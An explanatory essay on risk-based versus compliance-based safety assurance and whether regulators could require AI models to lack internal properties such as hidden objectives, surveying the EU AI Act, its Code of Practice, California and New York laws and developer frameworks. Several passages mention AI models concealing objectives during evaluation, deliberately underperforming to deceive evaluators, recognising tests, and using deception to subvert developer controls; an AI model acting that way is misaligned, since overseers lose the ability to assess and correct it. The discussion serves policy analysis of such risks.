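# Risk Management and Compliance in AI Safety Assurance: What Requirements on a Model's Internal Properties Would Take

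## What is the difference between managing risk and complying with a requirement?

Safety assurance uses evidence and argument to give someone outside a project justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Aircraft, medicines, boilers and cars all go through some version of it, and governments now ask for it from companies that build advanced AI. It comes in two broad forms. In risk-based assurance, the developer identifies what could go wrong, estimates and reduces the risk, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. In compliance-based assurance, the developer shows that the product meets requirements that someone else set in advance, each with a pass-or-fail test.

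AI developers mostly manage risk. Regulators could require something closer to a fixed specification if they had properties worth specifying and the tools to measure them. Many of the properties that worry safety researchers concern a model's internal workings, which ordinary testing can measure only indirectly.

### One car, assured twice

A self-driving car goes through both forms at once. Its brakes fall under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), one of the vehicle rules that countries agree through the UN Economic Commission for Europe. A British comparison of braking rules, carried by the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), gives the main test. The driver brakes from 100 km/h with the engine disconnected, and the car must stop within 0.1v + 0.0060v² metres, where v is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the limit is 10 + 60 = 70 metres. The squared term is the distance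 a car covers while slowing to a stop at a steady 6.43 m/s², the average deceleration the regulation requires. The other term allows a little over a third of a second for the brakes to take hold.

Seventy metres is the acceptance limit, the measured value that separates a pass from a failure. A car that needs 71 metres to stop fails, even if its maker has good reasons for the extra metre.

Regulators treat the driving software in the same car differently. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system over the software's whole life and demonstrate that the software poses no unreasonable risk, and the software must drive at least as well as a competent human. Bennett Jones' *First Global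 Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, names the regulations as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Neither sets a figure equivalent to the 70 metres. When the drafts came before the forum in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on management systems, safety arguments and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's note, also says that the draft sets no single bright-line metric.

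For the brakes, the people who wrote the regulation decided what counts as safe enough before this car existed. For the driving software, they required "no unreasonable risk", and the manufacturer has to define that in terms of particular traffic situations, particular failures and how often they occur. An inspector can check the brakes by comparing a measured stopping distance with a limit. The evidence for the software consists of simulations, track tests and road trials, plus the reasoning that connects them to the safety claim, so an inspector has to judge whether the argument is convincing and may well disagree with a colleague about it. The new rules combine both approaches, since they also require every automated vehicle to carry a data recorder, which an inspector can simply look for.

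### Hazards, residual risk and ALARP

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, such as a leaking brake line or a sensor that misses pedestrians at dusk. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define it as expected consequence. For a computer model whose outputs guide decisions, they write, in effect,

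R = Σ Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

where s is a situation that may arise, o is what the model puts out in that situation, and I is the cost of the two together. One lists the situations, weights each cost by its probability, and adds up.

Residual risk is what remains after all safety measures are in place, and it is never zero. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) starts from that premise and judges a system by whether its known residual risks fit the operational requirements, the policy constraints and the user's tolerance for risk. This judgment does not cover risks that nobody has identified.

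British regulators apply the ALARP principle, under which a developer must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Di Francesco and colleagues, some of whom work at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describe this as a duty to keep reducing risk until further reduction becomes disproportionate to the benefit. The principle usually comes with an upper limit on risk. A draft British rule for air traffic software, described in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001), requires risks to be both tolerable and ALARP, so a provider whose risk is already tolerable must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. A risk that was acceptable last year may therefore become unacceptable when a cheap fix appears, whereas the 70-metre requirement stays the same until somebody amends the regulation.

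Weld inspection involves both compliance and risk management. Codes for pressure vessels never permit a crack, though they may permit small gas pores depending on their size. An inspector who sees a crack in an X-ray image complies by rejecting the weld, without calculating the risk. The code does not settle whether a human, image-recognition software or both should read the images, which Di Francesco and colleagues treat as a question of risk. They tested the software on 246 images, and it passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. On their cost assumptions, a failure from an unrepaired crack costs nearly £49,000 on average, so the software's missed cracks alone cost about £1,500 per cracked weld, over four times the £350 for a human reading. On sound welds, the software saves most of that £350. The best choice therefore depends on the proportion of welds that are defective. If every defect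 were a crack, sending only the software's serious alarms to a human would be the best policy once more than 87.2% of welds were sound.

### Safety cases and conformity assessments

A risk-based claim is usually made in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Chapman (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's version for pumps that deliver drugs into a patient. The FDA ties the argument to the hazards of the pump's intended use and asks for more argument when the pump is riskier or more complex.

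Penny and colleagues, from Britain's aviation regulator and a safety consultancy, stress that the regulator needs explicit evidence of safety as well as a safe product. Their draft rule grades the rigour of that evidence from level 1 to level 5 and distinguishes direct evidence about the software from backing evidence that the direct evidence is trustworthy. At the higher levels it calls for a second, independent argument, partly because a single source of evidence can support only limited confidence. They note that testing is convincing only for claims below about 100,000 hours (a little over eleven years) between failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue more generally in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that where people need very high confidence, testing alone is insufficient and somebody has to understand the internal design.

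Conformity assessment is the corresponding step on the compliance side, the procedure by which a maker or an outside body establishes that a product meets its legal requirements. Compliance is better treated as one route to assurance, which leaves the question of how much confidence it gives. Casovan and Güçlütürk separate the two in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, where compliance means meeting set standards and assurance is a broader, deeper evaluation that builds confidence. But a brake certificate also gives an outsider justified confidence in the brakes, probably more than a written argument would.

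### What "inside the model" means

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. When a user types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers and passes them through layer after layer of arithmetic with the weights. The intermediate results are called activations. They exist only while the model processes that input, and a different question produces different ones. The last layer produces probabilities for the next fragment of text.

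An internal property is a fact about a model's weights, activations or learned mechanisms, rather than its observed outputs. Two examples that recur in debates about AI safety are a hidden objective, which the model pursues without disclosing it, and a gap between what the model represents as true and what it tells the user. To look for such properties, researchers need white-box access, which is permission to inspect weights and activations as well as answers. One of their tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations.

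Outputs alone do not settle these matters because a model that conceals a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two. A car's brakes work the same way whether or not they are being inspected, but its software can behave differently during a test, as regulators of exhaust emissions discovered. An internal-property requirement would require a model to have or lack a stated internal property, as shown by a stated method.

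### Three meanings of "risk-based"

Regulators use the phrase "risk-based" in three senses, and arguments about AI law often slide between them.

Risk-based regulation can mean sorting AI systems by their potential for harm and placing heavier duties on the riskier ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes this as the model on which jurisdictions worldwide have converged, and gives the EU AI Act as one example. The sorting determines how much a developer must do but not what kind of duties it has, so a regulator could put a product in the top class and then apply only pass/fail tests. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that such regulation is incomplete without a measurable definition of risk, and proposes statistical checks against predefined risk thresholds. Those checks would count as compliance-based assurance even though they measure risk, because the limit would be fixed beforehand.

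It can also mean a duty to manage risk, and risk-based assurance belongs to this sense. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) reports that regulators in the EU, the Asia-Pacific region and parts of the United States are moving away from checklists and making organisations define, manage and document the risks of their own operations. This is a move away from fixed specifications.

Risk-based regulation can also mean that an agency sends its inspectors where it expects the most harm. *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* traces how changing ideas of risk-based regulation reshaped inspection in Britain, where inspection rates have fallen sharply. An inspector may choose which boilers to visit by risk and still hold each one to the same fixed limit.

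### Obeying a law that orders risk management

One might object that the distinction disappears once risk management is compulsory, because a company that assesses its risks when the law orders it to has complied with a requirement.

Legally, the company has complied, but the compliance concerns its conduct, and the safety of the product still rests on its own judgment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a similar point about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can be certified to meet. Auditors check whether management processes exist, but the standard does not address whether the staff understand what they manage. Two companies could hold the same certificate and release models that differ greatly in safety.

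American meat plants are a good example of how this works in practice. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe the system there, which goes by the name of hazard analysis and critical control points. A plant charts every stage of processing, finds the points at which it can control a danger such as contamination, sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and corrects any breach. An inspector can fault the plant for exceeding a limit, but the plant chose the limit. Massachusetts has a law on toxic chemicals that demands even less: companies must write a plan for using fewer of them and need not carry it out. (About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of their projects anyway.)

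The useful questions about any rule are who set the limit and whether it applies to the product or the paperwork. A requirement to have a risk assessment is pass/fail, but the company can still mostly argue for its own view of what the assessment has to show.

### Coglianese and Lazer's scheme

In the same paper, Coglianese and Lazer divide a company's activity into three stages (planning, acting and output) and classify rules by the stage they apply to. This helps in judging when each kind of rule makes sense.

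| Kind of rule | Stage | What the company must do | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-based | Planning | Analyse hazards and make a plan, usually also follow it | Companies differ, and results are costly to measure |
| Technology-based | Acting | Use a stated technology or method | Companies are alike, and their technology is stable |
| Performance-based | Output | Reach or avoid a stated result | Regulators can measure results, or a close proxy, cheaply |

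A rule requiring a one-metre rail along a cliff, an example from Penny and colleagues, is technology-based. The 70-metre stopping distance is performance-based because it lets engineers decide how to design the brakes. Compliance-based assurance covers both kinds of rule, so it does not necessarily involve officials designing the product. Risk-based assurance is mostly management-based.

The table is based on Coglianese and Lazer's assumption that a company generally knows better than the government how to reach a public goal, but lacks the motive to spend money on it or to reveal what it knows. Where the government can measure results cheaply, it should set the required result and let companies find the least expensive way to achieve it. If it cannot, but the companies all work in much the same way, it can find one good method and require every company to use it. If neither condition holds,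 as with chemical plants, planning is the only stage left to regulate. No laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals, and serious accidents are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

The paper uses a small model to show a weakness of management-based rules. Let C be the cost of planning, M the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and E(M) the gain it expects before it has planned. If E(M) − C is positive and M turns out positive too, the company will plan and follow through voluntarily. If E(M) − C is negative but M would be positive, the regulator only has to force the planning, which is the theory behind the Massachusetts law. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is likely the one where both quantities are negative. Then the regulator has to enforce both planning and follow-through. Companies will also write plans that minimise their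 own costs unless the regulator can judge a plan's quality, which a regulator with little inside knowledge does badly.

There is still a serious case for flexible rules. Penny and colleagues object that prescriptions encode the best practice of the year officials wrote them, and that they shift responsibility, because a provider who has done everything on the list has discharged its duty even if the list was wrong. Experience has not settled the dispute. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for an empirical basis for preferring goals or prescriptions and reached no definitive conclusion.

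Regulators can also combine the kinds. The US Department of Agriculture added fixed limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the meat plants' own plans. It did not think the limits could be enough on their own, since inspectors test few samples and meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results arrive.

### If the inside of a model became measurable

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this reasoning to AI and favor management-based rules. AI systems differ in design, use and the problems they cause, and nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, which counts against prescribing one technology. They think performance standards would also work poorly, because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them.

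Better instruments could make monitoring less difficult. Suppose a regulator could establish, reliably and at modest cost, whether a model has a hidden objective. The regulator still could not measure the harm that objective might one day cause, but Coglianese and Lazer accept a well-correlated proxy for harm. Performance-based rules would then be feasible, each stating a property, a method for measuring it and an acceptance limit. They would fit a later scheme from the National Academies, which separates rules about means from rules about ends, and rules about one pathway to a problem from rules about the whole problem. Under that scheme, a ban on hidden objectives would be a rule about ends that covers a single pathway.

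For compliance with a requirement on a model's internal properties to reduce risk, the instrument would have to measure the property accurately, and the property would have to track real harm. Researchers could check the instrument's accuracy by building reference models with a known flaw and seeing whether the method finds it. They would need separate evidence that the property tracks real harm.

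Technology-based rules would gain less from good measurements. The measurements might show that one training method reliably prevents a flaw, and a regulator could then require that method, but only if developers worked in similar ways and continued to for some years. Management-based rules would stay available and probably improve, since a developer could write limits on internal properties into its own plan, much as a meat plant's plan sets limits at its control points.

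Nobody in this literature quite argues for the shift in these terms, so it is better to treat it as a question than as a school's position. Seth and Sankarapu come closest. They argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, and they want internal evidence to count. But they would add it to the voluntary access that outside evaluators already receive before a model's release. They expressly prefer this to near-term legal mandates because they think the science of reading a model's internals is too immature to close the gap on its own. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the task of making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights anyone can download. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect AI regulation to become more specific over time, but their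 argument does not depend on measuring internals.

Companies and uses would still differ even if the instruments were perfect. In the 2003 scheme, those differences are mainly a reason against technology-based rules, but Coglianese and Lazer add that a uniform performance limit can also be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. With AI, the variety of uses probably matters more than the variety of companies. Coglianese and Crum point out that the same kitchen knife can dice a tomato, open a parcel or fend off an intruder, and that examining the knife does not always reveal the harm. Likewise, a model that helps a fraudster write convincing letters may have no hidden objective.

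Some properties might avoid this difficulty. A ban on hidden objectives could plausibly apply to every use, because it is hard to name a legitimate use for which a customer would want a model with an aim concealed from its own developer. A simple ban on any gap between what a model represents as true and what it says could not apply to every use, because a model that writes fiction or plays a bluffing game should produce statements that it represents as false. Somebody would have to decide in which settings the gap counts as a fault, and the requirement would have to specify them.

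## What do the rules for frontier AI require today?

The main European and American rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, require developers to manage risk and disclose how they do so. A few clauses also set fixed technical requirements, mostly for how a company guards its models and how quickly it reports accidents. None of these rules requires a developer to show that a model has no hidden objective.

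### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting of guidance on these duties said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them.

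Article 55 of the Act requires those companies to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It does not set a level of acceptable risk.

The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out ten commitments on safety and security. A company can sign the code to help show that it meets Article 55, but signing and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line.

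Under the Code, a company starts by listing the systemic risks its model could pose. The list must include four: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

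The company then compares the result with risk tiers that it defines itself, mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is. The company must normally send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision by the time the model goes on the market.

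The rule against going ahead with unacceptable risk is strict, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself, much as an American meat plant chooses its own limits for contamination. The AI Office can dispute a company's justification, but it has no figure of its own to compare it with. It can compare the company with others, because the measures must be "appropriate", a term that refers partly to best practice. The glossary defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of such models. The AI Office can therefore challenge a company that falls behind its competitors more easily than an industry that is careless as a whole.

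### The Code's fixed requirements

Some of the Code's clauses are close to pass/fail. A company must report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Companies must also encrypt unreleased weights with at least 256-bit security during storage and transport, and check at least every six months who has access to them. They may substitute other security measures that achieve the same objectives. The Code does not specify what the weights may contain.

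One exemption works a little like an acceptance limit. A company can skip some duties, such as external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already cleared. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant benchmarks of potentially dangerous skills. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. A model with modest skills and a hidden objective could meet the benchmark condition, and the other conditions would rule it out only if the company already knew of the objective or had grounds to suspect it.

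### What the Code asks about a model's internals

The clearest reference to internals is in an appendix on evaluation teams. These teams must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and other technical details. Gradients show how small changes to the weights would change the model's output, and logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next piece of text. Independent outside evaluators should get adequate access on the same terms.

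This is a real concession to white-box testing, though the words "as appropriate" leave much of the decision to the company, and the list does not mention the weights. The rule sets conditions for testing but does not require an evaluator who uses the activations to look for any particular property, and a model cannot fail because of what its activations contain.

The Code also requires companies to consider a model's propensities, which Samwald and colleagues define as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Their list includes misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking" and colluding with other AI models. A hidden objective might well produce any of these, but the definition refers to behaviour, so a company can assess them from outputs alone. Companies may include propensities in their risk tiers but don't have to.

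The Code's examples of evaluation methods do not include interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. They do include "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw and could use as reference models. The glossary also suggests using written reasoning that is representative of the model's "inner workings", but written reasoning is one of the model's outputs.

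The Code may still come to require more. It requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, reports that recent models have identified evaluations as such in their output, which could undermine the assessments that the AI Act requires. If reading activations became the best way to detect such deception, the existing wording would arguably require companies to do it, though they would still decide for themselves how much deception to tolerate.

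### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

The part of the Act closest to compliance-based assurance applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. These rules mostly apply to a frontier model only when someone builds it into such a system. The system's maker must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must then carry out a conformity assessment and put a CE mark on the system, as makers of toys and lifts do.

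The Act states these requirements broadly, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. These are technical documents that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems built to it have a "presumption of conformity" under Article 40 of the Act, which means the authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers that don't follow the standard must show in some other way that they meet the law. Makers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied the standards, and must otherwise go to an outside body. Makers of most other systems listed in the Act assess their own systems whether or not they have applied the standards.

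The standards are late. The Commission requested them in 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, which missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because makers had no standards to follow. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

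Even then, many of the numbers may come from the maker. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the maker defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires the maker to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use but sets no minimum. A standard could set one for a given use, and the rule would then resemble the 70-metre limit for brakes. None of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concerns a model's internal properties.

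Article 55 provides a similar route for frontier models. It allows a harmonised standard to create a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models, which the Code of Practice cannot do. If a standards body wrote a reliable test for hidden objectives, the test could therefore acquire legal weight without new legislation. It would remain optional, since a developer could still try to show compliance by other means.

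### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Both define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. These numbers determine which companies and dangers the laws cover, but neither law sets a numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

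California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, but the clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), lets the developer choose them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) treats SB 53 as a law about disclosure, reporting and transparency. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

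New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's closely but is stricter in places. In its framework, a New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, rather than how it "approaches" the subject, as in California. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

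The penalty gives a company some reason to keep its promises, but the company can change them without anyone's approval. If it materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A company is also more likely to break precise, demanding thresholds than vague ones, so the law could encourage companies to keep their thresholds vague.

New York nearly had a rule about the product itself. The bill that its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models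 without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the text with one modelled on California's law and dropped the ban, rather than making the original obligations more specific. The final law also leaves out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, though the examples in the statute all concern reporting and publication.

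The RAISE Act comes closest to addressing a model's internals in its definition of a critical safety incident. The definition includes cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This clause applies once the model has acted, so a developer that found a hidden objective the model had not yet acted on would probably not have to report it under the clause.

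### The companies' own frameworks

Because the laws leave the thresholds to the developers, much of the substance is in documents that the companies wrote for themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs thresholds for dangerous capabilities with safeguards. One threshold is reached when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is reached when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations it will use to decide.

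Anthropic's policy addresses model internals more than the laws do. At the automated-research threshold, the company plans to examine its models' tendencies with assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", or tracing the computations inside the model. It also recommends that any developer at that stage make a strong argument that its training has not deliberately or accidentally given its models dangerous goals, or that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason. This recommendation is close to a requirement on internal properties, but it has no stated method or acceptance limit. A developer could also satisfy it through the second option, by showing that its controls would contain a model with bad goals.

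The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether they are sufficient. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The levels concern what a model can do, so a finding about its internals would count only as supporting evidence.

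Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025. Google sets "critical capability levels", tests models for them, and reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one. The framework also addresses models that might learn to undermine human control. One safeguard the company has proposed is to automatically monitor such a model's written reasoning, which is again an output.

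### Two cases of discretion

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared early versions of these three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were insufficient. A company can revise these conditions, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking those industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic also publishes a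 roadmap of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments, although GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic thinks falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

The old thresholds had already become difficult to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy updates that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. To its credit, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. But Anthropic had written the threshold, run the tests and judged a borderline result, and it could then rewrite the policy.

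Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument has some force, and the company says it can still pause when it sees fit. It also now publishes reports on its models' overall risk and aims to have outsiders review them. Still, a carmaker could not justify weaker brakes this way, because the 70-metre limit binds its competitors too. Anthropic would prefer a similar arrangement for AI, in which outside bodies govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

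In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers in general should have to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries. Those industries usually use them to judge whether a system is safe enough to operate, whereas OpenAI's proposal would require one while the system was still being built. The EU Code already provides for lighter tests during development, at points the company chooses, and requires the full assessment before the model reaches the market. New York's transparency report is due only when the model is released.

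Earlier review would matter most for a model that could do damage inside the company before any customer used it. Earlier review alone would not remove the developer's discretion over thresholds, because somebody must still decide whether the argument in a safety case is good enough. If the developer decides, it has about as much freedom as it does now but must put its reasons in writing sooner. A regulator with the power to refuse would take over that discretion and would need enough expertise to use it. In either case, the developer could support its argument with measurements of the model's internals, but would not have to unless the rule required them.

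### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What the developer must show | Who judges | Whether internals count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | That it evaluates the model, mitigates systemic risks, reports incidents and protects the model | The company first, then the AI Office | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | That systemic risks are acceptable under the company's own criteria | The company, with outside evaluators in most cases; the AI Office can dispute the result | Evaluators get access to activations "as appropriate"; no internal property to meet |
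| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 and August 2028) | That the system meets the legal requirements, with a presumption of conformity if it follows harmonised standards | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body | No internal property to meet |
| California SB 53 | That it publishes and follows its own risk framework and reports incidents | The company sets the thresholds; the state enforces disclosure and adherence | Not required |
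| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with more detail and faster incident reports | The company sets the thresholds; the state enforces disclosure and adherence | Not required; deceptive behaviour can be a reportable incident |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | That its safeguards and the remaining risk are justified at each threshold | Anthropic, with some outside review | Interpretability is part of planned assessments |
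| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | That safeguards are sufficient for the model's capability level | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from an internal group | Possible supporting evidence |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | That it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level once a model reaches a critical capability level | Google | Possible supporting evidence |
| OpenAI's September 2026 proposal | A safety case before a frontier training run continues | Depends on who has the power to reject the case | Possible supporting evidence |

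## How do other industries regulate what is inside a product?

Boilers, aircraft and medicines must meet requirements on properties their users cannot see, such as the soundness of a weld, the structure of a program or the chemical make-up of a tablet. Each requirement consists of a property, a way to measure it and an acceptance limit. Each also depends on some reason to believe the property affects safety, and that reason is much stronger for welds than for software.

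### Pressure vessels

A pressure vessel is a closed container, such as a boiler drum or a gas tank, that holds a fluid at well above atmospheric pressure. If the wall splits, the contents expand suddenly and can throw steel across a factory. Most American manufacturers follow the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which many states have written into law.

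The code lists the permitted materials and gives each one an allowable stress, the most force per unit area that a designer may count on it to bear. According to *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), a study for the US pipeline safety regulator, a steel's allowable stress at ordinary temperatures is either the stress at which it breaks divided by 3.5 or two-thirds of the stress at which it stretches permanently, whichever is lower. A common vessel steel, SA-516 Grade 70, breaks at 485 megapascals (MPa) or more and stretches permanently at 260 MPa. The two results are about 138.6 and 173.3 MPa, and the code's table rounds the lower one down to 138 MPa.

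A balance of forces determines how thick a pressure vessel's wall must be. In a cylinder of inner radius R, the pressure P pushes the two lengthwise halves apart across a width of 2R, and a strip of steel of thickness t on each side holds them together. The stress in the steel is therefore 2PR/(2t), or PR/t. The stress along the length of the cylinder is half as large, so a vessel is more likely to split along its side, and the lengthwise weld matters most.

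If the stress may not exceed the allowable stress S, the wall must be at least PR/S thick. The formula in the code (paragraph UG-27 of Section VIII, Division 1) adds two corrections:

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

The term 0.6P allows for the higher stress on the inner surface of a thick wall. E is the joint efficiency, which reduces the strength that the designer may credit to the weld. It depends on how thoroughly somebody has inspected the weld, and Hexagon's *Joint Efficiency for Longitudinal Seams*, part of the manual for a vessel design program, describes it as a measure of inspection quality. For a vessel with a pressure of 2 MPa, a radius of 500 mm and an allowable stress of 138 MPa, the formula gives these results:

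| X-ray inspection of the weld | E | Minimum wall thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole length | 1.00 | 7.3 mm |
| Spot checks | 0.85 | 8.6 mm |
| None | 0.70 | 10.5 mm |

The weld may be equally good in all three vessels, but a maker who skips the X-rays must use about 43% more steel because less is known about the weld.

Each spot check covers at least 150 mm of weld, and the code requires only one for every 15 metres or so, about 1% of the length. Yet spot checks let the maker leave out more than half of the extra thickness. They work because the inspector chooses the spot after the welder has finished. If a spot fails, the maker must X-ray two more spots, and if either of those fails, the maker must redo the whole stretch or X-ray all of it.

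The X-ray image has its own acceptance limits. As with the welds that Di Francesco and colleagues studied, a crack of any length is a failure. So is any place where the metal did not fuse. In plate up to 19 mm thick, a streak of trapped slag can pass if it is no longer than 6 mm. The maker must repair whatever fails and then X-ray the repair.

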